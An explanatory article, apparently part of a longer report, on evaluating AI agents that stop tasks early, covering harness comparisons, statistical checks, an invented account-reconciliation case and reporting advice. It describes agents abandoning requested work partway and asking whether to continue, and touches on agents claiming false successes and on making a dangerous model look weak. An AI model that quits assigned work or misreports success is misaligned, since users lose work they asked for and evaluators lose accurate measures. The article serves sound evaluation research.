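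When Sonthalia and colleagues reran the agents without a token cutoff, the results depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5's mean score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was higher than its score when it judged each text directly. GPT 5.6 Sol's score at extracting product details more than doubled. But at judging whether products matched a shopper's search, it still scored only about half as high as it did by answering directly. The cutoff had hidden some ability in the first two cases, but the low score in the third needs another explanation.

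Unused budget can be a misleading sign of early stopping, as two runs by Claude Sonnet 5 show. In both, the agent had to extract product details, and it handed the whole job to a small ready-made model without training it. One run used 4.68 million of its 5 million tokens and the other used 1.00 million, so the second looks like an early stop. But both scored far below the 0.444 that Sonnet 5 achieved by answering directly. Their scores were 0.194 and 0.113, and the order in which the paper lists the scores and token counts suggests that the run that used more tokens did better. The main fault seems to have been the choice of method, which an instruction to keep going might not have changed.

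### Trying another harness

The largest reported change comes from SkillHorizon's finance tasks. With the same tasks, tool allowances and requested level of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9 of 50 (18%) in the study's main harness and 42 of 50 (84%) in OpenAI's Codex. Failed final answers fell from 38 to 8, and runs that exhausted the tool allowance fell from 3 to 0.

The difference is too large to be chance, and it proves that the model can do most of these tasks. The model may still not have been stopping too early, because three things changed at once: how the agent called its tools, how its requests reached the model, and how the harness shortened a long history. For instance, the main harness required the agent to put its tool calls in a single object in JSON, a strict text format, while Codex let it call the business operations directly.

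The comparison also depends on which tasks it includes. Across all 150 finance tasks in the main harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of about 90% of the separate goals but met every requirement in only 17% of tasks, so most of its failures there must have been fairly near misses. In the document tasks, where it quit after 11 of 81 pages, its average completion on the largest tasks was 40.6%. Nobody has reported its results on the document tasks in Codex, so the comparison leaves out some of the clearest early stops.

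MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives a second example, with a smaller change to the setup. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set of ARC, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old actions instead of dropping them. The model's output also fell to a sixth of its former length. The higher score with much less output suggests that the official harness had been discarding information the agent needed. The default score was misleading even though the agent wasn't short of effort.

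METR, by contrast, found no statistically significant difference between harnesses when it measured two models' time horizons in February 2026. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, METR's simple loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness that generates several possible actions at each step and picks the best. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

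METR also worried that Claude Code might need more tokens, so it raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

This is evidence that neither the harness nor the token limit was holding these models back much. It is weaker evidence that the models had reached the limit of their ability, because a higher token limit makes no difference to an agent that stops on its own. Two harnesses can also give the same low score because the model stops early in both. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex with an offer to do more. The METR researcher thought that prompting agents not to give up early could make them perform moderately better, but didn't test it.

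Perhaps the SkillHorizon result was so different because METR's harnesses already suited the models, while SkillHorizon's shared harness suited GPT-5.6 Sol badly. The shared harness still allowed long runs. Grok 4.6 used it to complete a logistics task with 256 bookings, making 3,571 tool attempts, 170 of which produced errors.

To find out what made the difference in a case like this, an evaluator can start with the worse harness and change one component at a time. If the score jumps when the tools change but agents stop no later than before, the tools were the problem. If agents work longer when the harness handles their history differently, the old handling was probably causing them to stop early.

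### Checking the gain on unseen tasks

A remedy can appear to work for two statistical reasons, and both are easy to miss when an evaluator is rerunning failures.

The first is luck on the second attempt. Suppose an agent has a 35% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It will fail about 65. If the evaluator reruns only those 65 with a useless remedy, the agent will solve about

0.35 × 65 ≈ 23

of them, and the score will seem to have risen by 23 points. The evaluator should instead run every task both with and without the remedy.

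The second is choosing the best of many remedies. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 35%, the standard error of the score is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 4.8 percentage points

If eight prompts have no effect, the highest rate measured among them will still exceed the true rate by about 1.4 standard errors on average, or 7 points. Testing the top-scoring prompt on tasks that weren't used to choose it removes this bias.

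METR uses a separate test set to check whether the evaluator has tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks as a sign of this, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the test tasks. Ideally, the test set should also include other kinds of work. If a persistence prompt improves results on help pages but worsens them on software repairs, METR would call the original failure a tradeoff, even if the fix was easy.

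### When knowing whether to continue is the skill

So far there have been two explanations, that the agent couldn't do the work or that it could have and stopped by habit. But deciding whether to continue also takes skill. An agent should keep working if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that more work will succeed, V is the value of success and c is the cost of the extra work. An agent may stop too early because it behaves as if V were low or c were high. A clear instruction can correct that, so it makes sense to call it a default. An agent may also stop because its estimate of p is wrong. Telling it to keep going doesn't improve the estimate.

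These invented figures show the difference:

| | Keeps working when more work would succeed | Keeps working when it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 10% |
| With a persistence prompt | 90% | 70% |
| With better judgement | 90% | 10% |

The last two rows look identical on a test set where more work always succeeds. The persistence prompt has changed how willing the agent is to continue, and the agent has become worse at telling when more work is likely to succeed. The prompt can still be worth using in an evaluation, where wasted tokens may be the only downside.

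The best real example comes from Epoch's study, where Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, the method known to work, and abandoned it after several negative experiments. It may have given up too easily, misread the results, or been unable to find the fault in its own implementation. A human researcher who often dropped the right idea after a few bad results would be a weaker researcher, and it would be odd to blame only their work habits. Yet they might get a much better result if a colleague told them to check the implementation and try again.

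In METR's harness comparison, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, judged at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it instead of trying another approach. That judgement was apparently correct, and stopping by default is a more plausible explanation here, though the agent may have lacked a better idea.

An instruction can also replace one error with the other, as it did in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* when Qwen3-8B was allowed to answer from memory. Sonthalia and colleagues call managing the token budget "itself a capability". Eight of the 21 runs that exhausted the budget delivered no answers, even though the agents could check their balance at any time and had been told the harness would cut them off.

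This argument applies when the agent is really uncertain whether more work will help. Some early stopping is a bad habit rather than a missing skill. An agent that finishes ten pages of sixty and asks "Shall I continue?" doesn't need a better estimate of its chances, since the user has already asked for all sixty.

A harness can sometimes make up for an agent's poor judgement about when to stop. If a reliable test shows whether the work has succeeded, a simple loop can keep sending the agent back until it passes, and the agent never has to judge whether continuing is worthwhile. An attacker trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked, so an evaluator estimating that risk should treat poor stopping decisions as fixable. Open-ended research often has no such test, so someone has to decide which disappointing results deserve another week of work. An agent that can't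 make that decision lacks part of the ability the evaluation is supposed to measure. Whether an early stop counts as an inability or only a default can therefore depend on what is being evaluated.

### An invented case

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can reconcile accounts. In each task, the agent must match a month of bank payments to a company's invoices, using up to 400 tool calls. The evaluator has 100 development tasks and 100 test tasks.

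On the development tasks, the agent solves 34. It hits the limit on 8 and submits a wrong or unfinished answer on 58, with a median of 70% of its calls unused. Many transcripts end after the first page of payments, with an offer to do the rest. The evaluator adds three sentences to the prompt:

> Nobody can answer questions during this run. The bank statement lists every payment. Finish when you have matched each payment or marked it as unexplained with a reason.

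None of this shows the agent how to match a payment. The results are:

| Condition | Development tasks solved | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 34 | 35 |
| Default prompt, second set of runs | 36 | not run |
| Neutral continuation message | 45 | not run |
| Three added sentences | 58 | 55 |
| Three added sentences, 800 calls | 59 | not run |
| Three added sentences, second harness | 60 | not run |
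| Three added sentences and a hint about the method | 79 | not run |

Repeating the default runs changes the score by a couple of tasks through chance alone. Adding the sentences raises it by much more, and the median number of calls rises from 110 to 260, so the agent is doing more work. Doubling the allowance and changing the harness then make almost no difference. On the test tasks, the gain is 20 points. Treating the two sets of runs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 34 points, so the evaluator can be fairly sure that there is a gain, but not how large it is.

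The evaluator also includes 20 tasks that nobody could complete because a page is missing from the bank statement. The agent correctly reports the gap in 17 of them with the default prompt and in 16 with the added sentences. There is no sign that the added sentences make the agent invent matches to finish, although a small effect could easily go undetected in only 20 tasks.

With the new prompt, there are still 45 failures on the test tasks. In 31 of them, the agent never considers that one payment might cover several invoices. Giving the agent this idea as a hint, as in the last row of the table, raises the development score from 58 to 79. The agent can evidently use the idea once it is told, but the hint is task knowledge, so the evaluator shouldn't add the 21 tasks gained with it to the model's score. In 9 failures, the agent tries grouping invoices, gets one wrong total and drops the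 idea. In the last 5, it still stops early for no clear reason.

The agent stopped by default on about 20 of the 65 test tasks it originally failed. It failed another 31 because it lacked an idea the task required. Both explanations apply to 9 more, where it found the right method but dropped it after misjudging whether it was worth another try. The evaluator should leave the other 5 unresolved. The default score of 35% is a reasonable forecast for a company that plans to use the standard prompt, but someone asking what the model can do without help should use 55%.

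### What to report

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate on its own gives no indication of whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks. For readers to judge that, a published result should include:

- **Both scores.** Give the default score and the score after remedies, on the same unseen tasks.
- **Stop reasons.** Count how many runs ended in a submission, a message without a tool call, each kind of limit, or a technical fault.
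- **Unused allowance.** Give it for failed runs separately, along with how much of the task they had completed.
- **Remedies tried.** Print the exact wording, include the remedies that didn't work, and note any that contained task knowledge.
- **Score against budget.** Show the curve, and the share of unsolved runs that were still going at the end of it.
- **The harness.** Name the version and describe its tools, how it handles a long history, and what it does when the agent tries to stop.
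- **Impossible tasks.** Report how often the agent broke a rule or claimed a success that wasn't there, with and without the remedies.

METR's guidelines also call for someone to read every test run that scored below the maximum and record why the agent failed. This takes a lot of time for a large test, but without those records, readers of the results can't check a claim such as "most failures were early stops". If excluding or rerunning tasks significantly lowers the total score, METR treats that as a warning sign, since a developer might want a dangerous model to look weak. A developer advertising a product has the opposite incentive, so the evaluation report should state how many runs the evaluator repeated and the score before those repeats.

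Finally, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggests having another team try afterwards as a check. If the first team mistook an early stop for inability, that is one of the easier mistakes for the second team to find, because the second team can start by telling the agent to continue.
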